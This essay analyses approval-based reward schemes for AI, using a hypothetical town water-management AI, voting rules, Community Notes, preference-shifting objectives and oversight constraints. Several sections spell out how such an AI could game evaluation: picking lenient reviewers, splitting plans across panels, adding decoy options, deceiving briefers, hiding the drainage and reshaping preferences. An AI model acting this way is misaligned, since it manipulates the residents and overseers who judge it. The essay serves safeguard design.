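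Another explanation is that people favour whatever is already in place. Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in 2013, and support rose there too. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton concluded in 2016 that this preference for the status quo explained the rise better than any discovery of unexpected benefits. Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher who worked on the Stockholm scheme, has also said that many of its new supporters believed they had supported it all along. If so, asking people why they changed their minds won't establish why support rose, because many of them don't know that they did. Support may also have risen because Stockholm ran extra buses during the trial or because press coverage became friendlier.

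The timing of the referendum helps separate these explanations. Elster argued that if a person is free both to do what they want and not to do it, necessity can't have shaped the want. Stockholm had switched the charge off at the end of July, traffic had largely returned, and voters could keep the charge off by voting no. Resignation and simple attachment to the current arrangement are therefore unlikely to explain the yes vote. Neither is easy to rule out for the later rise to 70%, when the charge was permanent and few people expected it to go away.

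The town could copy this design for the meters by installing them for two years, returning to flat bills for six months, and then holding the survey. Residents would have recent experience of both systems and a real choice between them. The trial would be expensive, and the AI could still campaign during it, but approval under those conditions would be much better evidence of learning than approval of meters that nobody can remove. The town couldn't test the drainage this way, because refilling a drained wetland doesn't reliably bring back what lived there.

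## Whose disapproval counts, and can the agent choose them?

Plan 5, in which the AI surveys only the people who gain from the drainage, scores 12 points under all four remedies. Each remedy specifies which standards or beliefs go into the formula for *d*, but none specifies *G*, the group of people who answer.

### How an agent can change who answers

An AI could send each plan to whichever reviewer is most likely to approve it. Suppose nine of the town's ten inspectors reject any plan that harms the wetland, and the tenth approves everything. If the town assigns inspectors at random, a harmful plan gets through 10% of the time. If the AI chooses the inspector, the plan gets through every time. The AI needs only the inspectors' past decisions to work out whom to choose.

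Some businesses have also been able to choose who evaluates them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although the true figures were typically higher.

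The AI could also split a plan so that no reviewer sees all of it. Suppose three streams feed the wetland, and it would survive losing any one but not all three. The AI sends one proposal to each of three panels. Each proposal diverts a different stream and saves 5 points. Only 5% of each panel objects, so each proposal scores 4 and the three together score 12. If one panel saw all three, 85% of its members would object and the score would be −2. Nobody has told the panels anything false, and each may fully understand its own proposal.

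An AI can also treat people differently depending on how they will respond, like the chatbot that gave harmful advice only to its most gullible users. Suppose only 3,000 of the 10,000 residents ever answer surveys. The AI could repair their leaks within a day and let the other 7,000 wait for months, and a survey would find almost nobody dissatisfied.

The town's population can change too. At present, 8,000 of the 10,000 residents object to draining the wetland openly, and the plan scores 0. If 2,000 of the objectors move away and 2,000 newcomers who never knew the wetland replace them, objections fall to 60% and the score rises to 4. An AI that ran the water supply for twenty years might cause this change just by deciding which new houses to connect first.

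### Counting the answers

Even if everyone answers, the result depends on how the designers count the answers. Suppose 500 people live in a hamlet at the end of a long, leaking pipe. Disconnecting them saves 11 points. Everyone in the hamlet objects, and nobody else minds. The careful plan saves 10 points and also has 500 objectors, but they live around the town, on streets the AI would dig up.

The table compares four counting rules. Under the veto, a plan fails if more than half the residents of any of the town's twenty districts object. The hamlet is one of these districts. For the *bridging* rule, the town has two camps, each of 5,000 people, that usually disagree with each other. The penalty is 20 times the share of objectors in the more hostile camp. Both groups of objectors are split evenly between the camps.

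| Counting rule | Careful plan | Disconnect the hamlet |
|---|---|---|
| Average (*V − 20d*) | 9 | 10 |
| 20-point fine if a majority objects | 10 | 11 |
| Veto by any district | 10 | Blocked |
| Bridging between two camps | 9 | 10 |

Under three of the four rules, the AI scores higher if it leaves 500 people without water. Averaging yes-or-no verdicts even rewards the AI for concentrating harm on fewer people. It would lose 12 points if it took a tenth of everyone's water and 6,000 people objected, but only 1 point if it took all the water from 500 people.

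The AI could even disconnect ten such hamlets without paying the fine, because 5,000 objectors would be exactly half the town, which is not a majority.

The veto protects the hamlet only while it is its own district. If the AI persuaded the council to merge it with a neighbouring district of 600 people, the objectors would be 45% of the new district and could no longer block the plan. Or the AI could keep the boundaries and persuade 250 residents of the hamlet, far fewer than it would need to change a vote of the whole town. The veto also doesn't protect a minority that is spread out. If the AI switched to a cheaper disinfectant that is dangerous for the twenty residents who have kidney dialysis at home, one in each district, no district would have close to a majority against it. The veto could also block the repairs in the careful plan if the roadworks all fell in one district and its residents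 objected.

A less drastic protection is a floor on how badly a decision can turn out for anyone. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, maximise total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a set level. They show that this amounts to giving extra weight to exactly the people who would otherwise fall below it. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, then calculated how each person would fare under different rules. Without a floor, some people did worse than if the chatbot had picked answers at random, even under the rule that maximised total welfare. A floor prevented this, but average welfare fell further as the floor rose, and most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people.

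This result is useful because it measures how much is given up to protect minorities, but it relies on a model of people's preferences that uses only fifteen features of each answer. A floor also requires the designers to know how much each person would lose, which they can't learn from a yes-or-no verdict. And anyone who can get extra weight by reporting a large loss has a reason to exaggerate.

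### Agreement among people who usually disagree

The best-known bridging rule is in Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write notes to correct misleading posts and other users rate them. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give its formula for predicting the rating that user *u* gives note *n*:

*rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n*

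Here *μ* is how generous raters are overall, *i_u* is how generous this rater is, and *i_n* is how helpful the note is. The product *f_u f_n* measures how well the rater's leaning matches the note's. The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings. If only one side likes a note, the product accounts for its good ratings and *i_n* stays low. The basic rule is to publish a note if *i_n* is above 0.4 and its leaning *f_n* is between −0.5 and 0.5.

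Under a rule like this, an AI can't score well by pleasing only one camp. Plan 5 would score badly if farmers and birdwatchers were on opposite sides. But the formula accounts for only one dimension of disagreement, usually left against right, and people in the hamlet may belong to both sides. Truong and colleagues point out that bias can also follow race, gender, age and wealth.

The AI might also influence who appears to disagree. Suppose farmers and firms both gain from draining the wetland, and the AI asks them a hundred minor questions on which their interests differ, such as whether to do maintenance at harvest time or at the end of the tax year. The algorithm would then record them as opponents, and their shared support for the drainage would look like agreement between opposing groups.

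Truong and colleagues tested the published algorithm on simulated raters. Even when all the raters were honest, it often failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes. When about 20% of raters conspired to mark down helpful notes with a particular leaning, they suppressed all of those notes and hardly affected the rest. With polarised raters, as few as 5% could suppress most of the targeted notes. These attacks barely changed the share of unhelpful notes that got through. So a bridging rule seems easier to abuse for blocking things than for approving them. That is reassuring if residents are judging the AI's plans, but worrying if they are judging an ecologist's warning about those plans.

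In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker also tested AI-written text live under this rule. Their system wrote 1,614 notes on X over three months, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 100, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher than the human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. X published a smaller share of the AI's notes than of the human ones (13% compared with 18%), at least partly because the AI's notes tended to arrive later and get fewer ratings.

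An AI can therefore write notes that people with opposing politics both find helpful, but people can find a note helpful without checking it. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose training models on predicted bridging scores. They warn that this could lead to "helpfulness hacking", where a model learns to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. They also expect such a model to drift towards bland, inoffensive text. Some of them work on Community Notes at X, so they have little reason to exaggerate the danger, but they haven't tested the proposal.

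*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which 9,386 people used altered social media feeds for up to six months. Some feeds prioritised bridging posts, and the main result was less polarisation without a loss of engagement. But software classified the posts by their text, so the experiment provides little evidence about a system that needs the approval of opposing groups.

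### A voting rule that nobody chose

Many designers never choose a counting rule. They combine ratings from different people and train one model on them, as in ordinary RLHF. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the ratings but isn't among the model's inputs *hidden context*. Who gave each rating is usually hidden context. They prove that a model trained in the standard way on enough comparisons ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that an option wins when raters compare it with another:

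*Borda(a) = average over the other options b of P(a beats b)*

In the proof, training adjusts each option's score until the model's average predicted win rate for that option matches its real one, and options with higher win rates end up with higher scores.

This rule ignores how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and 80% of its users come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The majority gains slightly, while students who need the money lose a great deal. Asking more people doesn't help. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if each person makes only one comparison, a population in which nobody cares looks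 the same as one evenly split between passionate opponents. Under some assumptions, two comparisons from each person can be enough to tell these populations apart, but only if the designers record which answers came from the same person.

The Borda count also depends on which options are on the list, and in the town the AI writes the list. Suppose 60% of residents prefer the careful plan to draining the wetland. The AI adds a third option, draining the wetland and painting the pumping station orange, which everyone likes less than plain drainage.

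| Option | Against careful plan | Against drainage | Against orange version | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful plan | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Drainage | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Drainage with orange station | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The drainage now wins, although most residents still prefer the careful plan to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to give near-duplicates less weight, but someone has to decide how similar two options must be to qualify.

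Residents who saw through the trick could defeat it by lying. If everyone who favoured the careful plan claimed to prefer the orange pumping station to the plain one, the drainage's Borda count would drop to 40% and the careful plan would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

Some developers replace the ratings for each pair of options with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule to one that ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. The orange pumping station would no longer help the AI, but a 51% majority would count as much as a unanimous vote.

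Who is in the pool matters as much as the rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model trained on anonymous ratings affects people's welfare as if it answered each question by picking a random rater and copying their choice. If farmers supplied 60% of the ratings, the model would in effect follow them 60% of the time, even if they were only 15% of the town. The proof adds up welfare one question at a time, so it leaves out harm that only several decisions together would cause, such as the harm from diverting all three streams.

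Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the model predicts a range of scores for each option. They tested it on a dataset that mixes ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, an ordinary model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A model that scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range did so 13.4% of the time and became only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. In the town, scoring plans by the worst 1% of reactions could protect the hamlet, which has 5% of the population, but would miss the twenty dialysis patients, who make up 0.2%.

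### Drawing evaluators by lot

The most direct way to stop the AI from choosing its evaluators is to draw them at random from everyone affected, using a lottery it can't influence. A representative sample of residents cuts plan 5 from 12 points to −2, because 85% of them object. With a sample of 100 people, the score would usually fall between about −3.4 and −0.6, so chance is very unlikely to restore the plan's high score. Random sampling alone doesn't lower the scores of the campaign or the hidden drainage, which stay at 11 and 13, because the chosen residents have seen the same advertisements as everyone else and know as little about the wetland.

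If the AI knows in advance whose names the lottery will draw, it needs to win over only 56 of the 100 people, instead of more than 5,500 residents, to make plan 5 beat the careful plan. So the town should draw the sample after the AI has committed to a plan. Someone other than the AI also has to decide what counts as one plan. Otherwise, a lottery could send each of the three streams to different people and make splitting easier.

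The town must also limit how often the AI can resubmit a rejected plan. Suppose a random panel of eleven people decides by majority, and 60% of residents oppose a plan. About a quarter of panels would still approve it. If the AI could make trivial changes and resubmit the plan to a new panel each time, it would have a 76% chance of approval within five attempts.

Evidence from human auditors is encouraging. In their two-year experiment, Duflo and colleagues had some of the Gujarat plants use randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks on their work. These auditors reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass plants that broke the pollution standard. The better reports also led the plants to reduce their pollution. But the reform changed several things at once, so the results can't be attributed to random assignment alone.

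Random samples are expensive. If the town paid each of 100 residents $20 to spend an hour on a plan, each plan would cost $2,000, and judging 1,000 plans would cost $2 million. The town would have to reserve the lottery for important plans or train a model on the sample's verdicts, which brings back the problems of pooled ratings. Randomly chosen people also know less than volunteers. The birdwatching club might have spotted the effect of diverting three streams, but a sample of 100 could easily include none of its members. Small minorities would often be left out too, since about 82% of such samples would include no dialysis patient.

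### People who cannot be asked

A lottery can only draw people who exist and can answer. Lead in the river water would harm children, who have no say in a survey of adults. Draining the wetland would also affect people downstream, whom the town could choose to include, and people not yet born. A plan that pushed all its harms fifty years into the future might lose no points for them.

One idea is to have a language model answer for people who are missing. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) suggests caution, because telling models to judge as members of particular demographic groups brought their judgements closer to those of groups they already favoured but made them worse for the others. The finding comes from three English-language tasks in a single collection of ratings. The study could also compare the models' judgements with real answers from living people, but nobody could check a model's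 impression of residents in 2080.

The town could instead appoint a guardian to answer for future residents, but it would have to decide how much the guardian's verdict should count. Counting the verdict as one vote in 10,000 would let it change a plan's score by 0.002 points. If the verdict made up half of *d*, it could change the score by 10 points, and the AI would have a very strong incentive to influence the guardian.

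## Can the remedies be combined, and what does the combination give up?

The town can combine current-time approval, informed approval and a random sample, because each fixes a different part of the formula for *d*. Current-time approval fixes people's standards *sᵢ*, informed approval fixes their beliefs *bᵢ*, and a random sample fixes the group *G*. The town would draw residents by lot, brief them fully, and score each plan by the standards they held before the AI acted.

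It needs all three. If it leaves one out, the AI still drains the wetland:

| Safeguards in place | 3. Campaign | 4. Out of sight | 5. Ask only those who gain | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's standards, full information | −2 | −2 | 12 | Plan 5 |
| Today's standards, random sample | −2 | 13 | −2 | Plan 4 |
| Full information, random sample | 11 | −2 | −2 | Plan 3 |
| All three | −2 | −2 | −2 | Careful plan, with 9 |

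The safeguards don't have to work perfectly. Plans 3 to 5 each save 15 points, so they beat the careful plan only if fewer than 30% of residents object, but 85% do. The briefing is the weak point, because whoever writes it has to know about the drainage. The AI does better by draining the wetland secretly if the chance that anyone finds out in time is below about 27%.

The combination gives up the water meters. Half of the briefed residents object to them, so the meters score 8 and narrowly lose to the careful plan. Residents would have rated the meters at 16 after living with them.

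If the town used hindsight instead of today's standards, with full information and a random sample, the meters would win with a score of 16. But the campaign's score would return to 11, so the AI would run it if meters weren't an option. It might be better to try meters in 200 randomly chosen homes, then tell the people in the sample how many households kept theirs. This would change residents' beliefs about living with a meter, but probably not their values. The meters would win if the results persuaded slightly more than 5% of residents. The town couldn't test the drainage this way, because it can't undo the drainage.

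### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues looked for a single rule that would handle changing standards well. They compared eight objectives for a DR-MDP, five of which appeared in earlier sections. The table shows the result of each objective for Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist, and for Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Influences Bob? | Makes Derek a poet? | Main weakness |
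|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Yes, over three or more steps | No | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the AI | No | Yes | Gives no credit for helping people improve |
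| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for this step only | No | Yes | Can't plan, and still favours clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must leave their development unchanged | No | No | Often does nothing |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | No | No | Often does nothing |

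Only the last two objectives reliably leave both men alone. They also leave Diana on the couch, since her ratings are the same as Bob's. Constrained real-time reward selected inaction in all five examples, and ParetoUD did so in four. So each of the eight objectives either permits influence that most people would find undesirable or is so risk-averse that it often selects inaction.

Carroll and colleagues say their examples prove only that each of these eight objectives can fail, which leaves open whether another rule could succeed. They also argue more generally that any rule that uses only the ratings and what causes them to change must treat Bob and Diana alike. But a rule could use more information, such as people's ratings of changes to themselves. Diana could then welcome becoming someone who enjoys exercise, even while she is too tired to want any. The researchers are also cautiously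 optimistic because people often manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having a theory of whose preferences count.

### Influence that every version of a person accepts

ParetoUD is the researchers' own attempt to allow good influence without having to define it. The name combines "Pareto efficient" and "unambiguously desirable". Let *EU_θ(π)* be the total rating that a person in state *θ* would be expected to give the AI's policy *π*. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

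*EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop)* for every state *θ* that the person could reach

where *π_noop* is the policy of doing nothing. In other words, no version of the person would have been better off without the AI. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD then discards any policy that another one improves on for some version of the person without being worse for any other.

The best argument for ParetoUD is an example in which maximising real-time reward conflicts with a person's preferences both before and after they are influenced. Suppose a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they rate being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Both versions of the person would rather be left alone at every step. But over two steps, leaving them alone earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing them once and then stopping earns 0 + 25 = 25. Maximising real-time reward therefore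 means influencing them, which ParetoUD forbids.

ParetoUD does sometimes recommend acting. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI could encourage either choice. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying undecided is worst. Both careers pass the test and beat inaction, so the AI should encourage one of them, though the rule doesn't determine which.

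Such agreement is rare. Natural Bob rates each step of conspiracy theories 110 points worse than being left alone, so he blocks even one step, however much influenced Bob would like it. Tired Diana also blocks the nudge to exercise. Every version of a person that the AI could bring about has a veto, so a more capable AI may have to satisfy more versions. If it could turn someone into a person who despised all help, it would need that version's agreement before helping at all. Applying the same standard to the town would give each resident a veto, and the 500 people who object to the careful plan would stop the repairs.

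The rule also doesn't reliably exclude manipulation. In another of the researchers' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this, because the original Charlie gets the two units he wanted and the anxious Charlie would be even unhappier with one. But the anxious Charlie rates his situation at −5 at each step, while the original Charlie rated his at −1. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. It seems objectionable to me, because the rule compares only the results of influence and so can recommend frightening someone.

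### How far ahead the AI plans

Changing the planning horizon is simpler than choosing whose ratings count, but it doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out influence that takes too long to work or to bring a benefit, such as the town's campaign, which overtakes the careful plan only in the seventh year. But it can also leave out the later harm from influence, as with clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

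There may not be a single point at which influence becomes worthwhile. In one of the researchers' examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one fewer in each step after that.

| Horizon (steps) | Total for doing nothing | Total for influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
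| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influencing the human increases the AI's net reward only when the horizon is 6 to 15 steps. A designer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to make the system safer would create an incentive to influence the human.

Designers also can't assume that a system is short-sighted just because it makes one choice at a time. Suppose a recommender picks each video separately, choosing whichever one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Its predictions are based on past sessions, which include the effects of recommendations it made later in each session, so each round of retraining makes it better at choosing videos that set up a long session. Carroll and colleagues show that, if its predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same behaviour as planning the whole session in advance. Real recommenders have less accurate predictions and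 users whose habits change, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

With the combined safeguards, the outcome in the town depends less on the time horizon. The campaign scores lower than the careful plan every year when judged by today's standards, so a longer horizon never gives it the higher score.

### Setting limits on influence

A newer proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), accepts that AI systems will change what people value and tries to limit how they do it. It criticises ParetoUD as too conservative, but slightly overstates this by saying that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction always passes the test of unambiguous desirability, but in Taylor's case it then ranks below both careers.

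In their framework, an AI maximises its estimate of a person's well-being within several limits:

- It must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person must not regret the result too much when looking back.
- The AI must not change the person's preferences too much or too quickly.
- It must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, where those beliefs affect what they want.
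- The less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The limit on changing preferences has a simple form. Let *Δ(t)* be the distance at step *t* between the preferences the person is expected to have with the AI and those they would have under some baseline. Then

*Σ Δ(t) ≤ B*, and *Δ(t) ≤ δ_max* at every step

where *B* is a total budget for influence and *δ_max* is the largest gap allowed at any one time. This could permit a gentle nudge for Diana. But a lasting change uses up some of the budget at every step. If Diana's preferences shift by 1 unit for ten years, this costs as much as a shift of 5 units that wears off after two. The formula therefore penalises a good habit for lasting.

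The limit on false beliefs would be very useful in the town because it covers silence, which a ban on deception might not. If the AI drained the wetland without telling anyone, residents would still believe the wetland was there, so the AI would have made their belief false and broken the limit. However, none of these limits determines who is asked, so plan 5 could still get through.

Kanwal and Tran's proposal is an untested sketch. They leave open the baseline, the size of each limit and how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone with an addiction, whose existing preferences may be part of the problem. The proposal is more flexible than ParetoUD mainly because it leaves the difficult choices to designers.

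### Penalty, constraint or veto

When objections count as a penalty, a large enough saving can outweigh them, even if they are counted accurately. Designers can prevent this by capping the points for savings, as the town does at 20. Without the cap, a plan that drained the wetland and earned 27 points for savings would score 10 despite objections from 85% of residents, and would beat the careful plan.

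A hard constraint prevents this trade. If the AI must choose the plan that saves the most money among those that at most 10% of residents object to, no saving can justify a plan that 85% oppose. But the AI would still gain by deceiving the briefers. If it could keep the drainage out of the briefing, so that only 10% objected, it would save 15 points instead of the careful plan's 10. That is a gain of 5 points, compared with 4 under the penalty.

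The forum post *Chaining the evil genie* describes an extreme version of this problem. Someone tells an AI to maximise paperclips "without displeasing humans", and the AI injects everyone with drugs that make them feel pleasure.

The AI's choice also depends heavily on where designers set the limit. If the limit were 50%, the AI would install the meters, to which exactly half of the briefed residents object. At 49%, it would repair the mains. A constraint could therefore allow the meters, which the AI would not install under the penalty, but only by overruling half the town.

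In an online exchange with Wei Dai, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considered an overseer who inspects a model's inner workings, and suggested making the overseer's approval a constraint instead of a penalty. The model would then have less to gain from exploiting the overseer's mistakes. Dai asked what would provide the reward in that case. In the setup Hubinger had in mind, the model would learn its task by imitating the answers of a person with AI assistance, and the overseer would separately check that the model was transparent.

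Dai was fairly optimistic about that version. He was more worried about systems that are also rewarded for answers an evaluator likes, because a transparency constraint doesn't stop them from exploiting flaws in that evaluation. He pointed out that a line of thought might happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement even if it had nothing to do with attacking the overseer, and training would reinforce it because it scored well.

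Hubinger had doubts about his own suggestion. He expected transparency to be so hard to achieve that training would need to reward partial progress, which a constraint doesn't do. With a limit of 10%, for instance, a plan that 12% of residents oppose fails just as completely as one that 85% oppose. He also thought a constraint would do little to prevent gaming, because a model might develop goals of its own that it could advance by gaming the overseer.

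Another option is to keep the test out of training and use it only to reject systems. The advantage is that a test is more informative when those taking it have had no reason to prepare for it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with two people looking for a French speaker. One asks people to translate a phrase, and the first who can do it does speak French. The other puts up a poster promising £1,000,000 to the first person to ask for the money in French, and a passer-by who speaks no French gets ChatGPT to translate the request.

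But a veto can't do much if good systems are rare. In the post's example, a training method produces an aligned model 1% of the time, and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass a test. A model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. If half the models were aligned to begin with, passing the same test would raise the chance to 67%. Repeating the process until a model passes doesn't improve these odds. It can make them worse if designers use each failure to adjust the training, because they are then training the system to pass. Hubinger mentioned a similar approach, in which developers retrain until the overseer accepts a model, but he doubted it would be competitive.

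*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful if kept out of it. What developers leave out of training affects how well they can measure alignment afterwards. The town might train its AI on the verdicts of briefed residents, and use the ecologist's photographs of the wetland only to decide whether to put the AI in charge. Training would then put no pressure on the AI to produce misleading photographs. But an AI that planned ahead, knew about the photographs and had the goal of being put in charge would still have a reason to fake them.
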